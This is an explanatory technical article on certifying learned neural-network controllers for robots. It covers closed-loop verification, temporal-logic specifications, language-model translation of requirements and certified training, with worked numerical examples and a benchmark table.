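# Robustness certification of learned controllers for autonomous robots

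## What does it mean to certify a learned robot controller?

A learned controller, or policy, is a neural network that maps a robot's state or sensor readings to motor commands. Engineers train it from data or by trial and error, usually in simulation, so it has no written rules that they could check by reading. Certifying such a controller means proving that the robot meets a precisely written requirement whenever stated conditions hold, or putting a statistical bound on the probability that it does. The methods come partly from control theory, the study of feedback systems, and partly from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

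### The closed loop

A robot's sensors measure its state (position, speed, joint angles), the controller, a neural network, turns the measurements into a command, the motors carry it out, and the sensors measure the resulting state. Engineers call the physical system, or the equations that model it, the plant, and they call the controller and plant interacting over time the closed loop. The main difficulty, according to Everett (2021) in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, is that the network's output at one step influences its input at the next, so any looseness in an estimate of the output compounds over time.

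A very small loop shows most of what matters. Let x be the lean of a balancing robot, in degrees, and u the correction from its motor. The plant is

x⁺ = 1.1x + u,

where x⁺ is the lean one step later. Without a correction the lean grows by 10% a step and the robot topples. The controller is a network with two neurons:

u = −0.5(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1).

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For leans between −1 and 1, the formula reduces to u = −0.5x. Outside that range the command saturates, staying at −0.5 for leans above 1 and at +0.5 for leans below −1.

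Start the robot at a lean of 2. The first neuron gives 3 and the second gives 1, so u = −0.5(3 − 1 − 1) = −0.5, and the next lean is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7. The same arithmetic gives the rest:

| Step | Lean x | Command u | Next lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.7 | −0.5 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.37 | −0.5 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 1.007 | −0.5 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 0.608 | −0.304 | 0.365 |

From then on each step multiplies the lean by 0.6, and the robot settles upright.

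### Why trials are not enough

That was one trial. A tester could add runs from 1.9, 1.8 and so on, but there are infinitely many leans between −2 and 2, so almost all of them would remain untested. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) notes that neural networks in general have an effectively infinite input space, so checking every input is not feasible. The problem is worse for real robots, since even a basic controller for a four-legged robot reads 48 numbers at every step. Trying just ten values for each would mean 10⁴⁸ combinations, and a fall may depend on a whole sequence of them.

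A controller can have failures that are too rare for random trials to find. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* with a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. They applied four standard push tests, including constant pushes, short impacts and maximum-strength pushes in random directions. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. They then trained a second network to choose the pushes, within the same force limits, and it made the robot fall every time. Of 100 volunteers with a robotics background, each given five minutes with a joystick, only three made the robot fall.

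This controller was deliberately minimal, but Shi and colleagues also attacked a much tougher one that had been used in a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics contest. The robot fell, both in simulation and in physical tests, when they combined awkward velocity commands with errors of up to 3 degrees in its estimate of its orientation. The real estimator's errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the attack was plausible.

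A directed search of this sort is called falsification. It is very good at finding failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist. A proof requires an argument that covers all the cases together.

### The conditional form

Certificates differ a great deal in how people obtain them, but they share one form:

If the robot starts in a state from the set X₀, every disturbance stays within the set W, and the plant obeys the equations f, then the behaviour satisfies φ.

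Here φ is the specification, a requirement precise enough for a computer to decide whether a given behaviour meets it. It is often written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) frames the field of controller verification in nearly these terms: for all initial states in some set, the controller operating in its environment produces only trajectories that satisfy φ.

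The balancing robot is simple enough to certify by hand. Let X₀ be all leans from −2 to 2 degrees, let W contain no disturbance, and let f be the plant equation above. Let φ require that the lean never exceeds 2 degrees in either direction and stays within 0.5 degrees from the fifth step on. The lean after one step is an increasing function of the current lean (its slope is 0.6 in the middle and 1.1 outside), so a robot that starts with a larger lean than another still has the larger lean after each step. Every run that starts between −2 and 2 therefore stays between the run from −2 and the run from 2. The table gives the run from 2, and the run from −2 is its mirror image. Both satisfy φ, so every run between them does too.

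Now break the conditions one at a time.

- Start at 6 instead of 2. The leans go 6.1, 6.21, 6.33, and the robot falls.
- Start at 2, but let a steady wind add 0.4 at each step. The leans go 2.1, 2.21, 2.33.
- Start at 2 without wind, but on a robot with a heavier top, so that the plant's 1.1 is really 1.3. The leans go 2.1, 2.23, 2.40.

The certificate is still correct in all three cases because it didn't cover them. Each "if" marks an edge of the certified region, the set of starting states, disturbances and plant parameters for which the proof holds. The controller may still work outside this region (a start at 3 also recovers), but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

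Published certificates have the same form. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about a car with a neural controller on a straight road in a crosswind. If the wind shifts by no more than 1 per unit of time, and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. This guarantee holds for unlimited time but only within those bounds, so it does not cover a wind shift of 1.1 per unit of time.

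Sometimes a controller can be proven safe in only part of the range it was designed for. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied a set of 45 small networks that advise an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system was designed for an aircraft flying at 100 to 1,200 feet per second. Bak and Tran could rule out collisions only between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and only for a modified system that rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before running the networks. They found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. Their proof also assumes perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Because these assumptions favor the system, they make the collision more worrying and the proof weaker.

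### Four things that go by the name of certification

Much of the literature on "certified" networks concerns the network alone. The typical claim is local robustness: if the input changes by no more than some small amount, the output stays within a chosen set. Liu and colleagues write the general form as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where f now stands for the network and time does not appear. Researchers can check such claims on far larger networks than they can when the network is part of a control loop. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes one benchmark with an image classifier of 138 million parameters and another, on the stability of a controlled drone, with a network of 275 parameters.

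A controller can satisfy a claim of this type and still make the robot fail. The two-neuron controller is robust everywhere, since changing its input by 0.1 changes its output by at most 0.05, but the robot that starts at 6 still falls over. The same problem occurs with the full-size aircraft networks. A well-known property in that research requires the system to command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and closing. Bak and Tran explain that satisfying such properties does not prove the system safe, because safety also depends on how the aircraft responds and what the networks advise a second later. When they analysed the networks and the aircraft together, they found collisions in under a minute of computing. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in.

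The specification for a closed-loop proof usually concerns the states of the plant, whereas a network-only specification concerns the network's outputs (Tran and Xiang, 2020, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*). When people ask whether a robot is safe, they normally mean a closed-loop claim, which is also much harder to prove. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, explains that many tools verify behavior only up to a fixed time because approximation errors build up from step to step.

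A proof about the network alone can still be useful as part of a closed-loop proof. For the car in the crosswind, Daggitt and colleagues first derive a condition on the network from the requirement that the car stay on the road. Whenever the current and previous sensor readings, a and b, are both within 3.25 of zero, the output must satisfy |output + 2a − b| < 1.25. A network verifier checks this inequality, and a separate proof shows that any controller satisfying it keeps the car on the road.

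Statistical bounds give a weaker guarantee but have fewer requirements. Suppose a robot completes 1,000 independent trials without falling. If its true chance of falling were above about 0.3% per trial, this would happen less than 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so we can say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 0.3%. This certificate holds only if future pushes come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The learned attacker used against ANYmal broke that condition, so a controller can have a failure rate near zero under random pushes and still fail 100% of the time under chosen ones.

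Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations of the aircraft networks in encounters at equal altitude and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. In another 150 million encounters, with the aircraft closing vertically, they found about one collision per 21 million. Such risk estimates are useful for comparing two systems, but they would not have led anyone to the collision at 964 feet per second, because no colliding aircraft in the simulations flew faster than 453 feet per second.

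Finally, aviation authorities and similar bodies certify products, meaning they decide that a product may be sold or used. "Approval" is a less confusing word for this. Proofs can be part of the evidence, but they don't amount to approval. The aerospace company that contributed one of the competition's benchmarks describes checking a network's correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards approval.

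### Sound, complete and over-approximate

A verifier is a program that looks for a proof. It takes a network, a specification and, for closed-loop claims, a plant, and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". Ideally, "violated" comes with a counterexample. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a very simple one. If a function returns its input unchanged, and the specification requires an output of at least 1 for every input within 0.1 of 1, then the input 0.99 is a counterexample.

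A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true. It is complete if it can prove every true property, given enough time. Neither property is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and one that always answers "holds" is complete, though it also declares every false property true. When people in this field can't have both, they give up completeness. The scoring in the Ladner and colleagues competition reflects this preference, with 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong one.

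When a verifier is incomplete, the cause is usually over-approximation, which means computing a set that contains every possible outcome and perhaps some impossible ones. In the two-neuron network with leans from −2 to 2, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 0 and 3, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1. If a verifier treats these two ranges as independent, it concludes that u lies between −1 and 1. The true range is −0.5 to 0.5, because the first neuron can reach 3 only when the second is at 1. The wider range still proves that the command never exceeds 1.2, but it can't prove that the command never exceeds 0.6, though this is also true. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives the general rule that if the enlarged set meets the specification, so does the real one, but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

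Exact computation avoids the false alarms, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, according to Tran and Xiang. Over-approximations are faster to compute, but for large input sets they can become too loose to prove anything useful.

### From requirement to retraining

A certificate comes out of a longer process, and the specification has a different job at each stage of it.

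1. Requirement. People agree in ordinary language on what the robot must do, such as staying on the road, and this is what the specification will have to capture.
2. Specification. Engineers rewrite the requirement as a formula with quantities, thresholds and time limits. In *Vehicle* (2024), a language for this purpose, they write it in units such as metres, so that people can still read it, and software translates it into the rescaled numbers that the network takes in.
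3. Data and model. The specification determines which states and disturbances the training data and the plant equations have to cover.
4. Training. It becomes a penalty or a reward, so that the network learns to satisfy it. This encourages compliance and proves nothing.
5. Verification. It becomes the statement to prove, for every case in the certified region.
6. Deployment. Its conditions become operating limits, and the proof has to carry over to the software that actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that differences between a full-precision network and its deployed version can mislead every sound verifier known to its authors.
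7. Monitoring. Software on the robot evaluates the specification, or the conditions behind it, against live measurements and raises an alarm or hands over control.
8. Retraining. The specification stays fixed while the network changes, and the new network has to pass verification again from the start.

The last stage is easy to skip because retraining is supposed to improve the controller, but a retrained controller can still fail. Shi and colleagues further trained their minimal ANYmal controller against the pushes that had made the robot fall, all of which came from one side. When they then let a new attacker push from either side, it pushed from the other side and the robot fell again.

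## How does a safety requirement become a formal specification?

An adaptive cruise control has to keep a safe distance from the car in front. A verifier can't use that requirement as written, because nobody could tell from a drive log whether the car had met it. Someone has to choose the quantities, thresholds and time limits, and write them in a language with fixed rules. These languages differ mainly in how much they can express about time.

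### From input-output conditions to temporal logic

The simplest kind of specification is the input-output condition, which applies only to the network and does not involve time. It has the form P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where f is the network, P is a condition on the input x, and Q is a condition on the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that in the aircraft networks' rule about an intruder directly ahead, P is a set of ranges for the five input measurements and Q excludes the advice "clear of conflict".

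Researchers exchange such conditions in VNN-LIB, a file format that is hard to read. A robustness condition that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. The user also has to negate the property by hand, because the verifier searches for a violation. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 had no formal syntax or semantics, so different verifiers implemented incompatible variants of it. The paper defines a formal syntax and semantics for the new version.

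Reach-avoid conditions concern the robot's movement. The robot must enter a goal set G by some deadline T and stay out of an unsafe set A until then:

x(t) ∈ G for some t ≤ T, and x(s) ∉ A for every s ≤ t.

Many benchmarks use only half of this. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) includes one in which a simple model of a car has to reach a small box around the origin within 10 seconds, and another in which a cart on a spring has to keep all four of its state variables between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The car doesn't have to stay in the box, so it also passes if it drives through and out the other side.

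Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express longer and more tangled tasks. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in office 1", and combines them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "implies" (⇒) and four temporal operators: □ (always), ◇ (eventually, now or later), ○ (at the next step) and U (until). Manganaris and colleagues use a robot in an office building as their example. With brackets added, its specification is

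□◇office1 ∧ □◇office2 ∧ □(busy ⇒ ¬conference) ∧ ◇breakroom.

The robot must keep returning to both offices forever, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses the repeated visits with □◇, which means "always eventually".

The same sort of requirement can be expressed as an automaton, a small machine that reads the robot's behaviour step by step. For the two offices, the automaton needs three states, q₀, q₁ and q₂. It moves forward as the robot reaches the offices and returns to q₀ once the robot has been to both. The behaviour is acceptable if the automaton visits q₀ infinitely often. Automata can express every requirement that LTL can, and some that it cannot. The current state also records how much of the task the robot has completed, which is useful in training.

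LTL has no metres or seconds. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both, by building its propositions from inequalities on real-valued quantities and by giving each temporal operator a time window. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, include this formula for an aircraft:

◇[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89).

At some moment in the next half hour, the aircraft must be above 10,000 feet and flying at 200 knots or more.

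### The STL margin

STL can also score a run. The literature calls the score "robustness", a word with several other meanings in this field, so "STL margin" is safer. It is positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when the run violates it. The definition in Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, builds the margin of a formula from the margins of its parts:

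| Formula | Holds when | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| h > 0 | the quantity h is positive | h |
| ¬φ | φ fails | minus the margin of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold | the smaller of the two margins |
| φ ∨ ψ | at least one holds | the larger of the two margins |
| □[a,b] φ | φ holds throughout the window | the smallest margin of φ in the window |
| ◇[a,b] φ | φ holds at some moment in the window | the largest margin of φ in the window |

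The cruise control benchmark in Sasaki and colleagues' report shows how this works. Its specification is

□[0,5] (D_rel ≥ 10 + 1.4·v_ego),

where D_rel is the gap to the car in front, in metres, and v_ego is the speed of the car under neural control, in metres per second. The required gap is thus 10 metres plus the distance that the car covers in 1.4 seconds. By the table, the margin of a run is

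ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 5 of (D_rel(t) − 10 − 1.4·v_ego(t)).

In the benchmark's scenario, the lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road and the following car between 10 and 11, so the initial gap is at least 90 − 11 = 79 metres. The following car's speed is at most 30.2 metres per second, so the required gap is at most 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.28 metres. The initial gap therefore exceeds the required gap by at least 26.7 metres. The lead car then brakes with a commanded deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Because ρ is the minimum of this difference over the whole five seconds, a run that starts with a difference of 26.7 metres can't have a ρ above 26.7. The verifier must show that ρ is at least zero for every start in the given ranges.

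A proof for this benchmark rules out a controller that speeds up into the car ahead, but not one that fails to react to it. Suppose the following car ignores the lead car and holds 30.2 metres per second. Under the benchmark's equations, the gap after five seconds is still about 67 metres, even from the closest starting position, so this car satisfies the specification with a margin of nearly 15 metres. If the lead car keeps braking, the gap becomes too small before the seventh second, and the cars collide after about ten seconds.

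When a formula mixes quantities, the margin depends on the units chosen. For the aircraft above, the margin is the smaller of an excess altitude in metres and an excess speed in metres per second. Measuring altitude in kilometres instead can change which of the two is smaller, even though the flight is the same. Engineers usually have to rescale the quantities before the margin is meaningful.

### From metres to network inputs

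The cruise control formula uses metres and seconds, but networks usually take in rescaled numbers without units. *Vehicle* uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the physical quantities with proofs about the rescaled numbers.

The car in the crosswind shows what the translation involves. Its controller had to keep |output + 2a − b| below 1.25 for sensor readings a and b within ±3.25 metres, but the network doesn't receive a and b. It receives x₀ = (a + 4)/8 and x₁ = (b + 4)/8, which turn the range from −4 to 4 metres into the range from 0 to 1. The limits of ±3.25 metres become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and substituting a = 8x₀ − 4 and b = 8x₁ − 4 turns the inequality into

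|output + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4| < 1.25.

A road engineer could check the first version, but hardly anyone would notice a wrong sign in the second, even though this network has only two inputs. Outputs need converting as well. In the benchmark with the cart on a spring, one controller's command is the network's output minus 10, and for two others it is the output times 11. If an engineer forgets to subtract the 10, the proof will be correct but will apply to a different controller.

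According to the same paper, engineers usually write the specification three times, for the training software, the network verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the three agree. With Vehicle they write it once, and a compiler produces the other versions. The compiler doesn't extend what the underlying verifier can handle, so it rejects nonlinear constraints, for instance. Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, ran into such limits when they tried to formalise the path-following task of a centimetre-scale drone modelled on a winged seed. They tried both Vehicle and CORA, a tool that computes which states a closed loop can reach, and report systematic limitations in both.

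### Requirements that resist a formula

"Within 3.25 metres of the centre" has a counterpart among the network's inputs, but for a camera, nobody has a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the image contains a pedestrian. Such a formula could itself detect pedestrians, leaving little need for the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry raised this problem early on in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), asking what the specification could be for a module that tells humans from other objects.

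When engineers cannot precisely define a term such as "pedestrian", they write a list instead. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes listing the facts to perceive, such as a person's pose and motion, the conditions that affect perception, such as lighting, clothing and occlusion, and then a detection range and bounds on uncertainty for each scenario. Engineers can test a detector against such a list with labelled examples, but the people who label them still decide what counts as a pedestrian. Verifiers also lack a precise definition of "every image the camera will really see". Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common substitute, a small region around each image in the training set.

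Seshia and colleagues proposed writing a specification for the whole vehicle and none for the vision module. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is easy to formalise. This seems to me the right way to write φ, but it moves the difficulty into the proof, which now has to connect the true distance with the camera's output.

Traffic law is also difficult to formalize because its wording is deliberately vague. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) explains that undefined legal terms keep the law flexible but create legal uncertainty. "Drive considerately" has no agreed threshold, so whoever formalizes it has to choose one or leave it unspecified. *TR2MTL* (2024), which uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a temporal logic with time limits, leaves some of these values unspecified. Its overtaking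 rule requires the car to signal beforehand "for t seconds" but gives no value for t. A clause about driving slowly enough to react to traffic regulations becomes a single proposition about a "braking speed limit", which still has to be determined.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) suggests that the STL margin can help with terms like "sufficient" distance, since it measures how far a car is from a violation. This works once somebody has decided where a violation begins, as with the 1.4 seconds in the cruise control formula. Rules can also conflict, as when a car has to cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle. For these cases the paper describes "rulebooks", which rank the rules so that the car breaks the least important one.

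### Translation by language models

Few engineers can write temporal logic, so several groups have tried using language models to write it. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, five times each, and checked the 450 resulting formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. Given five tries, the models produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but this only helps if someone can identify the correct one.

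The errors are more worrying than the rate. The most common error, with 32 cases, was leaving out part of the requirement. In another 23 cases, the formula could be true even though the system had violated the requirement. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models got it right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong answer was "if neither condition holds, the override is available". This looks correct but doesn't restrict the override when one of the conditions holds, which was the point of the requirement. The word "unless" causes similar errors. In one example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, GPT-4o treated the word as a plain negation and dropped the "until" operator.

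Translating requirements into STL is harder because the model also has to get the numbers right. Ye and colleagues trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do this. On an older set of artificial sentences, it produced the correct formula 81% of the time, against 66% for Claude Opus 4.7. On their own benchmark, which includes physical units and arithmetic, a version of the small model that could call a calculator scored 51% in English, against 26% for Claude Opus 4.7. Much of that difference came from the strict automatic comparison. When people judged 100 of the English answers by meaning, both models scored 53%. Newer models probably do better, but even a translator that is wrong one time in ten needs a reviewer who can read the formulas.

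Some sentences have no single correct translation. Fushimi and colleagues discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" belongs only to C, the formula is

◇[0,10] B ∨ (◇[0,10] C ∧ □[0,10] ¬A),

and the robot may cut through A on its way to B. If it belongs to the whole instruction, the formula is

◇[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ □[0,10] ¬A,

and the robot may not. Their program keeps both readings, with a plausibility score for each, so that the user can look at a path for each one and choose.

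### Finding wrong and missing requirements

Showing people example paths is a good way to catch a wrong formula because they don't have to read logic. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a similar aid for LTL formulas, a tool that draws them as timelines. Software is better suited to finding contradictions between requirements. FRET, for example, takes requirements in a restricted form of English and passes them to programs that check realizability, meaning whether any system could meet them all.

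A missing requirement is harder to find because there is no formula to inspect. One approach is to compare two independent descriptions of the same task. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for programming tasks by deriving one formal specification from the written description and another from the tests, then checking whether they conflict. In six runs on 349 tasks with such conflicts, it detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 cases (62%). An audit of 99 wrong verdicts traced 69% to the step that matches the two versions and 20% to a specification that was wrong or too narrow. This work gives no comparable figure for robots, and a robot's requirements rarely come with a second description to compare.

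Specification mining, which Seshia and colleagues also proposed, infers formulas from recorded behaviour. It can reveal rules that experts follow without stating them, but not rules for situations that never occurred in the recordings, which are often the ones a safety requirement is meant to cover.

### Is a specification clearer than a reward function?

The main alternative to a specification is a reward function, which assigns points to each step of a run so that training can maximise the total. Manganaris and colleagues argue that specifications are more expressive and more concise than reward functions.

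For the cruise control, there is a good case for stating the safety requirement as an STL formula rather than a reward function. Suppose an engineer subtracts one point for each metre per second below the set speed, and 50 points for each step spent too close to the car in front. Whether the trained car will ever follow too closely depends on how the penalties add up over a whole drive, which nobody can tell by reading them. Under the STL formula, following too closely at any moment in the five seconds is a violation, and anyone with the log can check for it. However, a reward function can express which of two acceptable drives is better, and a yes-or-no formula can't. The STL margin and rulebooks recover some of this ability, but they bring back weights and priorities that somebody has to choose.

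A formula can be explicit and still be hard to get right. Manganaris and colleagues print the conference room clause without brackets, as □busy ⇒ ¬conference. Under the usual convention, □ then applies only to "busy", and the clause means that if the room is busy at every step, the robot is not in it at the first step. A robot that starts in the storage room satisfies this even if it later enters the conference room while it is busy. The intended meaning is obvious to a human reader, but a verifier would prove the clause as printed.

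The larger problem is that specifications can omit requirements, and they are no better than rewards in this respect. A proof covers only what the formula requires. The cruise control formula permits the car that holds its speed and crashes after ten seconds, as well as a car that brakes as hard as it can and stops in the middle of a motorway. Extending the window from five seconds to ten would exclude the first car. Excluding the second would mean adding a limit on braking and deciding when an emergency justifies exceeding it.

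## Where does the specification enter the training of a controller?

Training adjusts a network's weights in small steps to improve a score. A formula only classifies a run as acceptable or not, so engineers have to turn it into something that can improve gradually. They can derive rewards from the formula, use the STL margin as a loss (the quantity that training reduces), reduce a proven bound on the worst violation, or search for violations and train on the ones they find.

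### Rewards from temporal logic

In reinforcement learning, the robot receives a reward at each step, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected total. The reward usually depends only on the current state and action, which isn't enough for a requirement like "keep returning to both offices". A robot in the corridor between them should head for the office it didn't just leave, but its position doesn't show which one that is.

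The three-state automaton for this requirement supplies the missing memory. Training then works as follows:

1. Software translates the LTL formula into an automaton.
2. At each step, a labelling function decides which propositions are true, such as "the robot is in office 1", and the automaton moves accordingly.
3. The network receives the automaton's state along with the robot's own.
4. The robot earns a reward whenever the automaton returns to q₀, which means that it has completed a round of both offices.
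5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, the first work of this kind, in 2014, used Rabin automata, but researchers later proved that for some tasks no reward based on a Rabin automaton's acceptance condition leads to the best strategy. Researchers have since moved to restricted Büchi automata, which never require a choice that depends on the future.

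The discount, which makes later rewards count for less, also affects whether the trained controller satisfies the formula. Suppose a robot earns one point for each round it completes and can take either of two routes. The short route takes 10 steps, but on each round the robot has a 5% chance of getting stuck for good. The long route takes 20 steps and is safe. If every step of delay reduces a reward by 5%, the short route is worth 1.32 points and the long one 0.56. Training will favour the short route, although a robot that keeps using it is certain to get stuck eventually and violate the formula. If every step reduces the reward by only 0.1%, the long route is worth 49 points and the short one 16, so training will favour the long route.

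With a suitable automaton and discount, the optimal policy satisfies the formula with the highest achievable probability. Training may not find this policy, so the reward alone guarantees nothing about the trained network. The reward also doesn't keep the robot safe during learning, which is one reason to add a shield that blocks unsafe actions.

### The STL margin as a loss

A robot that learns from rewards has to discover by trial which actions earn reward. When the score is the STL margin, software can calculate directly how a small change in each of the controller's weights would change it.

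Take the balancing robot again, with x⁺ = 1.1x + u, and give it the simplest possible controller, u = −kx, where k is the only weight. The requirement is that any lean of up to 2 degrees shrinks to at most 0.5 degrees in two steps. Each step multiplies the lean by 1.1 − k, so for a positive starting lean x₀ the margin is

ρ = 0.5 − (1.1 − k)²x₀.

Training starts at k = 0.3 and uses the run from x₀ = 1. The margin is 0.5 − 0.64 = −0.14, and its slope with respect to k is 2(1.1 − 0.3) = 1.6. A training step of size 0.1 raises k by 0.16, to 0.46, and the margin becomes 0.5 − 0.41 = 0.09. The training run now meets the requirement. However, a run from 1.5 degrees has a margin of 0.5 − 0.61 = −0.11. The training results don't show this violation because the loss didn't include that run.

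Software needs a differentiable model of the plant to calculate gradients, which describe how changing a weight affects later states. Manganaris and colleagues note that methods that train online directly on these gradients support only requirements on the commands, not on the robot's state. Other methods use the margin as a reward, or add a logical term to the loss while a network learns to imitate demonstrations. One system in their survey learned to pour in this way on a real PR2, a two-armed robot. None of these methods guarantees anything about runs outside the training set until a verifier checks the result.

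### Certified training

Certified training uses whole sets of inputs instead of sampled runs. A method called bound propagation takes a box of inputs through the network, layer by layer, and computes limits that the output can't exceed. The loss is the worst violation of the specification that these limits allow. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that bound propagation in their verifier, α,β-CROWN, is fully differentiable, so training can adjust the weights to lower the bound itself.

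In the example with one weight, the worst starting lean between −2 and 2 is 2 (or its mirror image), so the loss is

max(0, 2(1.1 − k)² − 0.5).

The loss is 0.32 at k = 0.46 and falls to zero at k = 0.6. At that point, the loss calculation itself proves that every start in the range meets the requirement.

The bound is exact here because the controller is linear. For the two-neuron controller, the crude verifier's bound on the command was 1, twice the true maximum. If the motor's limit is 0.6, certified training with that verifier would penalise a violation of 0.4 that can't happen. With the controller written as u = −w(ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1), the crude bound is 2w, so training can remove the penalty by reducing w from 0.5 to 0.3. The verifier can then prove that the command stays within the limit, but the corrections are weaker, and the robot recovers only from leans below 3 degrees,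 down from 5.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, apply the idea to a Lyapunov condition, which requires an energy-like function to fall at every step. They train the controller and the function together. They cover the region of interest with boxes, compute an upper bound on the violation in each box, and penalise any positive bound. After each pass through the data, they cut every unverified box in two along whichever dimension lowers the loss most, which focuses training on the difficult parts of the region. When training ends, α,β-CROWN verifies the final network, starting from these boxes and splitting them further where necessary.

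This last step is necessary because training can end with a low average loss but some boxes still unverified. If the bounds for the final weights were at or below zero in every box, they would be a proof, apart from rounding errors.

A simpler variant penalises the size of the output set. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) developed it for networks that learn from labelled examples, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers. At each step, the method encloses the commands for all states within a distance ε of the measured one in a zonotope, a symmetrical shape that takes little computation to pass through a network. The robot executes the command at the centre. Training uses the reward to improve this central command and shrinks the set by penalising the logarithm of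 its width.

The penalty applies to variation in the commands, whether or not that variation would violate the specification. The task still enters training through the reward. The method produces a network that is easier to verify, but Wendl and colleagues state that verification is still required afterwards.

The comparison with adversarial training, which uses single worst-case inputs instead of sets, is a good argument for training on sets. The adversarially trained controllers resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their proven worst-case performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. The set-trained controllers could be verified for input errors up to 9 times larger.

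### Counterexample-guided training

In counterexample-guided training, engineers train a network, search for states in which it violates the specification, train on those states and search again. In the one-weight example, a search at k = 0.46 finds a violation from a starting lean of 2, where the margin is −0.32. Training on that run raises k to 0.6, and the next search finds no violation.

This last search certifies the final network if a sound verifier has covered the whole region, but not if a falsifier has only tried many states. A falsifier can miss violations, as when the retrained ANYmal fell after being pushed from the other side. The loop may also never finish, since each repair can create a violation somewhere else.

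Training on counterexamples corrects the network's behaviour at particular points but doesn't tighten the bounds that a verifier later computes, so the network may be correct but very slow to verify. Shi, Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to estimate its state from sensor readings. The best earlier controller, which was trained on counterexamples, took 8.9 hours to verify. Their controller took 0.8 hours, and its proven region of attraction was 164 times larger. When the controller knew the full state, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds and the region grew 16-fold.

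Training can use both counterexamples and certified bounds. Shi, Li and colleagues keep a loss term for individual counterexamples because it removes most violations quickly, and the certified bounds can then make the result provable.

### The navigation benchmark

The 2026 ARCH competition, described by Sasaki and colleagues, included a benchmark for measuring how much training affects verification. A simulated robot starts at rest close to the point (3, 3). It has to avoid a square obstacle that extends from 1 to 2 in both directions, and after 6 seconds it must be within 0.5 of the origin in both directions. The benchmark has two controllers of the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. One comes from ordinary reinforcement learning and the other from set-based training. Four tools that compute reachable sets gave these results:

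| Tool | Ordinary controller | Set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
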